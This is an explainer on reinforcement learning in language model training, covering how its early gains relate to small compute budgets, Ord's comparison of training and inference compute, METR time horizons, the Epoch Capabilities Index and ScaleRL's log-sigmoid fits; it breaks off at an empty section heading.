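# Early gains from new AI training methods and how long they last

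## What is a training method's early phase, and how is progress measured?

A large language model is trained in several stages before release. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not practised answering correctly. Later stages provide that practice. Since late 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from one of them, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

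When developers take up a new training method, scores often climb quickly. The climb may be the start of a faster trend, or it may come from easy improvements that soon run out. It is hard to tell which, partly because "early" can refer to either time or compute. One can measure a method's early phase in calendar time, from the month developers first used it, or in compute, from the smallest training runs upwards. A two-year-old method is still early by the second measure if developers have used little compute on it.

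### Reinforcement learning with an automatic grader

RL of this kind needs tasks whose answers a computer can check. Suppose the task is to find the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026, which are 49. The grader is a few lines of code that compare the final number in the model's response with 49. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a lucky guess scores the same as a sound argument. The model writes sixteen separate solutions, and four of them end in 49, so the average score is 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the tokens of the four successful solutions a little more probable and those of the other twelve a little less, in proportion to each solution's distance from the average (+0.75 and −0.25). Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or dropping a bad approach, become more common, though nobody wrote a rule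 for them.

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, made this method famous. OpenAI gave no technical detail, but Lawfare, a law and policy publication, inferred that it probably rewarded a base model for correct answers to hard coding, science and maths problems, and let the model write out long working first. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. The method suits mathematics and programming because software can verify the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns that gains in these fields may therefore not carry over to work that is harder to check.

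Agentic RL applies the same idea to tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. The model might receive a software project with a reported bug, then read files, edit code and run programs for a hundred steps before stopping. The grader runs hidden tests on the result and assigns one score to the whole sequence.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Using this rule, Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese base model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) treats the link between inference compute and performance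 as a second scaling law that arrived with reasoning models.

Compute used in training and compute used to answer questions are easy to confuse on a chart. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard American maths competition, when it answered without extended working. The same model scored 47% with up to 16,000 tokens of working, 53% with up to 32,000 and 58% with up to 64,000. Part of what looks like a gain from RL therefore comes from using more compute for each answer, although training taught the model to make use of the extra tokens.

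### The crossover point

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded within days with the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He mostly argues for restricting chip sales to China, but he bases his case on an account of how AI improves. In his account, more training compute gives smoothly better results, and better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute needed for any given result. Every so often, developers also find something new to scale, as they had just done with reinforcement learning.

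Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL because it was new, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." Companies were hurrying to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. In the meantime, the field was at a "crossover point", where a powerful method was so early on its scaling curve that it could improve fast. Several companies could produce good reasoning models at the same time, but Amodei expected that to end soon as everyone moved up the curve.

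In an analysis of how far reasoning training can scale, Epoch AI could not tell whether the dollar figures in Amodei's essay described a real model or a general hypothetical, and noted that any view he held of rivals' budgets was presumably a guess informed by Anthropic's own data. The essay is good evidence that a leading developer thought RL budgets were small, but it contains no measured curve for RL and leaves open what happens after the crossover. Spending can grow tenfold only three times between $1 million and $1 billion, and the third increase costs a hundred times as much as the first.

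### A jump, a temporary rise or a lasting rise

A new method can change a trend in three ways. It can raise the level once, after which progress continues at the old rate. It can raise the slope for a few years, until whatever drove the extra growth runs out. Or it can raise the slope permanently, or at least for as long as anyone needs to forecast.

The table uses an invented index that stood at 100 when a new method arrived and had been gaining 10 points a year. In the "jump" row, the method adds 10 points once, and developers need a year to work it into their models. In the "temporary" row, the yearly gain doubles to 20 points for two years.

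| Effect of the method | Start | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| One-off jump in level | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Temporary rise in slope | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Lasting rise in slope | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |

After one year the three effects have produced identical scores, so no statistical method could tell them apart. The jump can be distinguished from the other two in the second year, but the temporary and lasting rises produce the same scores until the third. A forecaster who extends the first year's slope to year four will predict 180, which is 30 points too high if the method gave only a jump. The jump and the temporary rise are also similar, since a jump that takes a year to arrive is a rise in slope that lasts a year.

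Real charts raise the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a graph of the scores of Anthropic's models in which progress appears to speed up. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew the graph and found that a jump alone at the arrival of Mythos, a larger class of model, does not fit the scores, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. With so few models on the graph, there is considerable uncertainty about how much of the gain to call a jump. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats the trend since 2024 as temporary and says progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

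### Front-loaded in compute, steady in time

That prediction depends on the shape of the curve that links compute to scores. Amodei's essay illustrates scaling with a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks for $1 million, 40% for $10 million and 60% for $100 million. A curve like this is log-linear: it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. With dollars standing in for compute C, in millions, the score is

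score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(C).

Gains per dollar are heavily front-loaded. Going from $1 million to $10 million adds 20 points for an extra $9 million, or about 2.2 points per million. The next 20 points cost $90 million, or about 0.22 points per million. Each tenfold increase in spending yields a tenth as many points per dollar as the one before, and this holds along the whole curve, not only in its early part.

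A method whose gains are front-loaded in compute can still improve at a constant rate over calendar time, because exponential growth in compute exactly offsets the diminishing returns. If compute grows by a factor of g every year, log₁₀(C) rises by log₁₀(g) and the score rises by 20 × log₁₀(g) each year. Tenfold growth gives 20 points a year and fourfold growth gives about 12, for as long as the growth continues.

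The slope changes when the growth rate of compute changes. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute was growing around fourfold a year. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after its predecessor, o1, and used ten times as much training compute (almost certainly meaning RL compute). On the invented curve above, tenfold growth every four months adds 60 points a year. Once RL takes up a large part of total compute, it can grow no faster than the total, and the slope drops to 12 points a year. The slope can therefore rise temporarily without any change in the method itself.

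The same calculation covers better algorithms. An improvement that halves the compute needed to reach every score produces a one-time jump of 20 × log₁₀(2), or about 6 points. A steady supply of such improvements adds to the slope, and if they become larger or more frequent, the slope is steeper for as long as that continues.

No percentage can follow a log-linear curve forever. Amodei's example would reach 100% at $10 billion, and a real score would flatten before that, producing a saturating curve. Benchmark scores flatten partly because the test has too few hard questions, so a study of long trends needs a scale with no upper limit.

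### The time horizon

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To set each task's length, METR pays skilled people to do it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable timings. A modelling note by METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks. Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt is marked pass or fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The task length where the curve crosses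 50% is the model's time horizon.

A doubling means that the crossing point has moved to tasks twice as long. It does not mean that the model can work alone for twice as long, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that a model can do any two-hour job. The human timings come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons also vary by type of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts those for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter.

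The same note gives the usual error as a factor of about two in each direction, so a single doubling between two models can be noise. The error grows as models become too capable for the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR introduced longer tasks with its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

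### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all results together places models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, because results from other models link the benchmarks. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch set its numbers arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

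A point on the index does not correspond to a fixed gain in benchmark scores. The 20 points between those two models correspond to a rise from 7% to 87% on the mock AIME, but only from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. In its guide to the index, Epoch AI says that a slope has no meaning by itself, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, but this was only an observed match and may not still hold.

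Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the model to new data. OpenAI's o3 scores 144.3 in one of its tables and 146.8 in another, so scores are comparable only within a single fit. Even within a fit, they are uncertain. Epoch used one fit to date the 2024 speed-up from about 8 to 15 points a year. In that fit, the uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the faster rate. An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives that model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software.

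Both measures use tasks that are tidier than most work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees on its in-house work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Error in converting ECI points to hours may account for some of this gap, but is unlikely to explain a factor of 33 on its own.

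Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps in the way that a thermometer does. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may be a smaller or larger advance than going from one week to two, and a 10-point gain on the ECI may likewise mean more progress at some points on the scale than at others. If so, whether progress looks steady or gradually faster depends partly on the choice of scale, because smoothly stretching an axis can bend a straight line. Smooth stretching does not remove a sudden break in slope or change the ratio between the slopes just before and just after it. But that holds only if the scale stayed the same across the break, and Lewis suspects that it may not have in 2024. Progress accelerated that year on both the ECI and the time horizon, and a measurement artefact common to the two could have produced the acceleration.

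## How much of the early gain from RL came from its small budget?

When reasoning models appeared in late 2024, RL used so little of their training compute that OpenAI could give o3 ten times as much RL compute as o1 without greatly raising the cost of the whole model. Progress that depended on such cheap increases must slow once RL makes up a large share of the total cost.

Suppose pretraining a model takes 100 units of compute and RL starts at 1 unit. In the table, RL compute grows tenfold at each step while pretraining compute stays at 100.

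| RL compute | Total compute | RL's share of the total | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1% | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | 5.5 times |

On a log-linear curve, every row adds the same number of points, but the last one makes the model 5.5 times as expensive to train. The same arithmetic applies to any new stage of training that starts at 1% of the total budget. It can grow tenfold about twice, relatively cheaply, before it is as large as the whole original budget. Applying the table to real models requires knowing what share of the budget developers first spent on RL and how many points each row added.

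### When RL would catch up with total compute

Josh You tried to answer the first of these questions in May 2025, in the Epoch AI analysis that also assessed Amodei's dollar figures. The estimate of a tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3 comes from a chart in OpenAI's launch video, which plots scores on the AIME maths competition against training compute. The presenters didn't specify which kind of compute. Josh You inferred that it was RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little total training would have done very badly on the AIME.

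OpenAI did not disclose the absolute amounts, so You looked at three models whose makers had revealed more:

| Model | Estimated RL compute | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |

R1 used at least 6,000 times as much RL compute as Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, yet both models and Nvidia's had impressive benchmark scores. Nvidia and Microsoft needed little RL because they first trained their models on worked solutions from models that had already been through it, DeepSeek's R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. We can therefore learn little from their two low figures about how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier, and R1 is the better guide because it roughly matched o1.

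The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times R1's RL compute. You's forecast assumed that RL compute would keep growing at the pace set between o1 and o3, tenfold every three to five months. Total training compute was meanwhile growing about fourfold a year. At these rates, RL compute starting from R1's level would catch up in 8 to 15 months, which agrees with the forecast that the two would probably converge by 2026.

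If RL compute grows fourfold a year from then on, in line with total compute, a tenfold increase would take log(10)/log(4) = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. That is four to seven times as long as the three to five months it took before.

Josh You thought that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL reached the frontier of compute, but he wasn't certain. It could slow sooner if developers ran out of suitable problems. It could also continue after the growth in compute slowed, if better data and algorithms had caused most of the progress so far.

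### What the first round of RL was worth

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They fitted an S-shaped curve linking pretraining compute to GPQA Diamond scores for OpenAI's earlier GPT models, then found the amount of compute at which the curve reached o1's score. Reasoning models of this kind probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so a small amount of extra compute raised the score as much as a ninefold increase in pretraining would have. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, a ninefold increase takes 19 months.

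The figure is rough. Estimates for two maths benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also centre on about 10, but range from 1 to 100. The fitted curve leaves out improvements in pretraining algorithms, so the estimate could be too low. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning. The comparison also mixes the effect of training with that of longer answers. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to each, but even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half credited to training came from inference compute.

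Anthropic released better data in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the company's pretraining losses alongside scores on an internal capability index. Pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so when two models have the same loss but different scores, the difference must come from something after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, compared with 149 for o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports similar results for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

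Between o1 and o3, the score rose 6.5 points in four months as RL compute grew tenfold. If RL compute had grown fourfold a year, like total compute, it would have grown only 1.6-fold in those four months. On a log-linear curve, a 1.6-fold increase is worth a fifth as much as a tenfold one, or 1.3 points. If compute caused the whole gain, then roughly 5.2 of the 6.5 points, or 80%, depended on a growth rate that was possible only because RL's budget started small.

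That 80% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because o3 also benefited from other improvements. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that better RL environments (the tasks and their graders) drove a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025. If better tasks and algorithms produced half of o3's gain, the share that depended on the small budget falls to 40%. The estimate is also imprecise because Anthropic's index combines results from different evaluation set-ups.

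### Ord's comparison of training with thinking

The most pessimistic account of what happens next is *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in late 2025 by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that adding RL compute improves performance much less than adding inference compute does, that developers could ignore this only while RL cost almost nothing, and that this period was nearly over.

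Ord's argument starts with two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1. One plots AIME scores against RL compute and the other plots them against inference compute, each over a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more RL compute.

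OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this number, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The factor ranges from about 4,000 to 11,000, depending on the chart and whether one fits a straight line or an S-curve. Independent results also support the slope for inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improves at a similar rate on a mock AIME, as do several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

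The slope for RL has much weaker support. Both RL charts come from one company and use versions of the same maths competition. Ord looks for confirmation in two other comparisons. To reach the same score, o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1, and GPT-5 needs about a third as many as o3. The first comparison fits the rule that ten times more RL is worth three times more inference. The second fits only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. OpenAI has not published that figure, and Ord infers it from the rule itself, so the second comparison cannot count as evidence for the rule.

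Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but calls the RL data limited. It also points out that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one set of experiments, at much smaller scales than o1, an improved RL recipe gave more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard algorithm. Doubling the slope would make RL as effective as inference on Ord's charts and reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute in 2024, when it was a small part of the cost, so the early charts may show unusually inefficient RL.

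The slope also seems to depend on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. If this holds for frontier models, a slope estimated from models built on GPT-4o understates how much a stronger base model gains from RL.

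### The conversion to "GPT levels"

Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to produce a gain the size of a GPT generation. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the effect of 100 times more training compute. That is three tenfold increases, and RL needs twice as many as inference for the same gain.

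This is the weakest step, and Ord presents it as an educated guess. It multiplies two uncertain exponents, 3 and 2, to get 10⁶, so a modest change in either assumption can change the result by a factor of 100 or 1,000. With the steeper RL slope that better algorithms might give, the second exponent would be 1 and the result 1,000. If 100 times more inference were enough to match 100 times more training, the first exponent would be 2 and the result 10,000.

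The conversion also works only if RL, pretraining and inference produce the same kind of improvement. Epoch AI notes that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have made possible before, including many in METR's suite. RL's gains on those tasks can't be converted into an equivalent amount of inference compute.

Even taken at face value, the figures are less discouraging than they first appear. If a million times more RL has the same effect as 100 times more pretraining, then ten times more RL has the same effect as about 2.15 times more pretraining. That gain can be compared with what the developer would have gained by using the same compute for pretraining.

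| Increase in RL | Extra compute | Worth, at Ord's rate | The same compute spent on pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 units | 9 units | 2.15 times more pretraining | 1.09 times more pretraining |
| 10 to 100 units | 90 units | 2.15 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 to 1,000 units | 900 units | 2.15 times | 10 times |

RL is good value at first, roughly breaks even as it approaches the size of pretraining, and is poor value after that. Ord's rate therefore implies that cheap scaling ends at about the point calculated from the budgets.

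RL keeps contributing after its initially small budget has caught up, though less than during the catch-up, as long as total compute keeps growing. If a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute improves capability as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, capability rises with log(P) + ⅓ log(R), where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. For a fixed total, the best choice is to make R a third of P, which gives RL 25% of the compute. If a developer keeps that split as the total grows, the growth in RL compute adds a third as much improvement as the growth in pretraining compute. If the true factor for RL is 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, the best share rises to 40% and RL adds two-thirds as much as pretraining.

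Shen and colleagues found similar shares by experiment. In their fitted model, the best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The agreement may be a coincidence, because their largest budgets were around 100,000 times smaller than a frontier training run and their models mostly played chess. But the rising share suggests that Ord's fixed exchange rate is too simple, and that RL becomes a better use of compute as base models improve.

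### Whether longer answers are a lasting cost

Ord reports that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer reasoning. RL made Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat better at a given length of answer, but it also taught the model to use about 30 times as many tokens well, and the extra tokens contributed more. Developers pay for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every use. Ord estimates that the first 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute, up to November 2025, no more than doubled the cost of training. Another increase of that size would multiply the cost by a million, which Ord illustrates as five new data centres for every chip that xAI used to train Grok 4. That would leave "another jump or two" from RL beyond GPT-5. After that, further gains from compute would have to come mainly from longer and more expensive answers.

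Ryan Greenblatt disputes this reading in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Models now use more tokens partly because they take on bigger jobs, which would also take people more work. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If a later model does a ten-hour task for $50, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of what the person would charge. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for a rise in that percentage, such as paying $50 for the one-hour task. Only that kind of gain has a natural limit, because at some point the model costs more than the person.

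Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 mostly came from models handling larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post illustrates this with invented data, which clarifies the question but does little to settle it. Cost records could settle it. If the cost of models' longest tasks has doubled about as often as their time horizon, Greenblatt is right. If costs have grown much faster, the gains depend on the kind of spending that worries Ord.

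The price of a given result is also falling quickly. In a comparison by Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach a similar score in December 2025. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the price fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or five a year. Epoch's overall estimate is that prices fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, an answer that costs 30 times as much as before would return to the old price in 18 to 25 months.

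Part of the fall in prices comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning. Nvidia and Microsoft did a version of this when they trained on solutions from R1 and o3-mini. The next model learns from the long working that an earlier one needed to solve a problem, and can then often reach the answer with less computation. Computation that Ord counts as a permanent requirement can therefore be done once, during training. Epoch adds that distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the savings on ordinary work are probably smaller than benchmark prices suggest.

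Falling prices help users who want last year's capability, but users who want the best available result and developers trying to advance the frontier still have to pay for long answers. A newer development may matter more to them. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some models now keep improving when given far more compute on a task than they ever used on one in training. Developers can then get the benefit of very long work without running equally long attempts during RL, which weakens the link between the RL and inference budgets.

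### RL's share of compute in 2026

No leading developer publishes a breakdown of its compute budget, so little of this can be checked against actual figures. The clearest early sign of RL's share came from xAI, whose launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart suggesting that RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Ord judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point by November 2025 but were probably close.

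The one comparable report from 2026 concerns Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, says Cursor disclosed that it used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that the same is true across the frontier labs, but a specialised coding model is weak evidence for that. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), by Lambert, who works on openly published models, gives a more general comparison. It likens the rising cost of complete frontier post-training, the stages after pretraining, to that of pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most groups.

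RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time. RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL achieves 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15 to 35%. At the middle of each range, a model with equal FLOP in both stages spends two-thirds of its chip time on RL. A developer limited by chips would therefore feel that limit before RL reached half of the FLOP. Final training runs are also only part of the compute used for research and development. Epoch AI found that they took a minority of it at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, with experiments and other work making up the rest.

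You's prediction that RL would catch up came true at xAI, slightly earlier than expected. For the other leading developers it is plausible but unconfirmed. There is less evidence for the expected slowdown in capability gains, since Epoch AI later found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

One reason may be that training runs had more room to grow than the forecast assumed. Anthropic says, according to Radar Digital, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. You had put the largest runs above that level in early 2025 and expected fourfold growth each year. If Anthropic's figure counts every stage of training, the company advanced the frontier with well below the compute that this trend implies. As long as it had spare chips, such a company could still raise RL compute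 faster than fourfold a year by letting total training compute rise too.

Ord's assumption that pretraining had stalled, and that progress would have to come from RL and inference, has held up less well. It was a reasonable description of OpenAI at the time. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base model, so for 18 months the company's gains came only from post-training and RL. It also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

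Ord's narrower claim, that cheap RL scaling would end after another jump or two, is hard to test when base models are also improving. While OpenAI kept the same base model, outsiders could attribute an improvement to what came after pretraining. In 2026 pretraining and the later stage changed at once, so a developer's models could have kept improving as fast as before even if its gains from RL had shrunk to a fraction of their 2025 size.

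## What shape does one RL run follow as compute grows?

RL's effect is easiest to isolate within a single training run, because the base model, tasks and algorithm can stay fixed while compute grows. Released models change in too many ways at once to show what RL alone contributes. Several groups have measured single runs since late 2025, and most describe them with either a saturating curve or a log-linear one.

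### The log-sigmoid law

The usual saturating curve is the log-sigmoid law, which gives the score R after an amount C of RL compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL begins. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute, so A − R₀ is the total possible gain. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

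For example, a model might start at R₀ = 0.20 and have a ceiling of A = 0.60, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour).

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.236 | |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.164 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.164 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.032 |

This run would reach a score of 0.60 at 100,000 hours. Its scores at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours fit a log-linear trend exactly, and extending that trend would give a forecast of 0.73.

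The log-linear law, which Amodei's coding example followed, has the general form:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The middle of a log-sigmoid curve is close to a straight line of this kind. The length of the straight part depends on B, since going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. That is 16 times as much in the example, from 250 to 4,000 hours, and 4 times as much if B is 2.

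The S-shape comes partly from how the algorithm learns. As in the example of the sixteen solutions, it weights each attempt by how far its score is from the group's average. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average size of those weights is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.1 when it succeeds 5% or 95% of the time, and zero when every attempt gets the same score. The training signal from a fixed set of problems therefore shrinks as the model masters them. Problems that it never solves give no signal either, so a run can stall far below a 100% success rate.

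### ScaleRL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed the log-sigmoid law for RL on language models after a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of these and measured how often the model solved them every 100 training steps.

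The researchers first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours to see which ones still mattered in combination. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used as many, on slower chips, for the RL of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1.

Khatri and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first part of a run and comparing its prediction with the rest. The predictions held for two to three times as many hours as the fits covered. Fits to the first 8,000 hours predicted the curve up to 16,000, and a fit to the first 50,000 predicted the longest run up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the curve up to 45,000.

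This test is less demanding than it sounds. According to the fitted constants, the longest run had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run could add at most 0.03 to the score, and Khatri and colleagues estimate the error on their ceilings at 0.02. The fits are good evidence that a run flattens smoothly, but weaker evidence on whether early data can reveal where the flattening will start.

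The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. A power law, the standard curve for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered that to 0.74. The log-sigmoid law gave 0.645 from both starting points, close to the run's final result.

Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, and others only affected how fast the run approached it. The table gives the fitted values for four of the large runs.

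| Run | Ceiling A | Halfway point C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer answers allowed (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 attempts per update, up from 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger base model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

The run with long answers improves more slowly at first but finishes higher than the run with short answers. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the long-answer run has made only 18% of its eventual gain, while the short-answer run has made 79%. A developer who chose between them based on small experiments would wrongly pick the short-answer run.

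The loss function, which turns scores into changes to the model, also moved the ceiling. Numerical precision mattered too. Calculating the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling of an early version of the recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, because lower precision had introduced mismatches between the copy of the model that wrote the answers and the copy that learned from them. No one could have told from the curve alone that a software fault had caused the 0.52 ceiling.

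How the algorithm averages and normalises scores mostly affected speed. Khatri and colleagues say the same of the order of the problems and the handling of slightly outdated attempts, but their results for these are less consistent. In one experiment, dropping problems the model already solved 90% of the time raised the ceiling. Once they combined all the good choices, reversing any one of them mainly slowed the run and left the ceiling within the margin of error.

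### Where the two laws part

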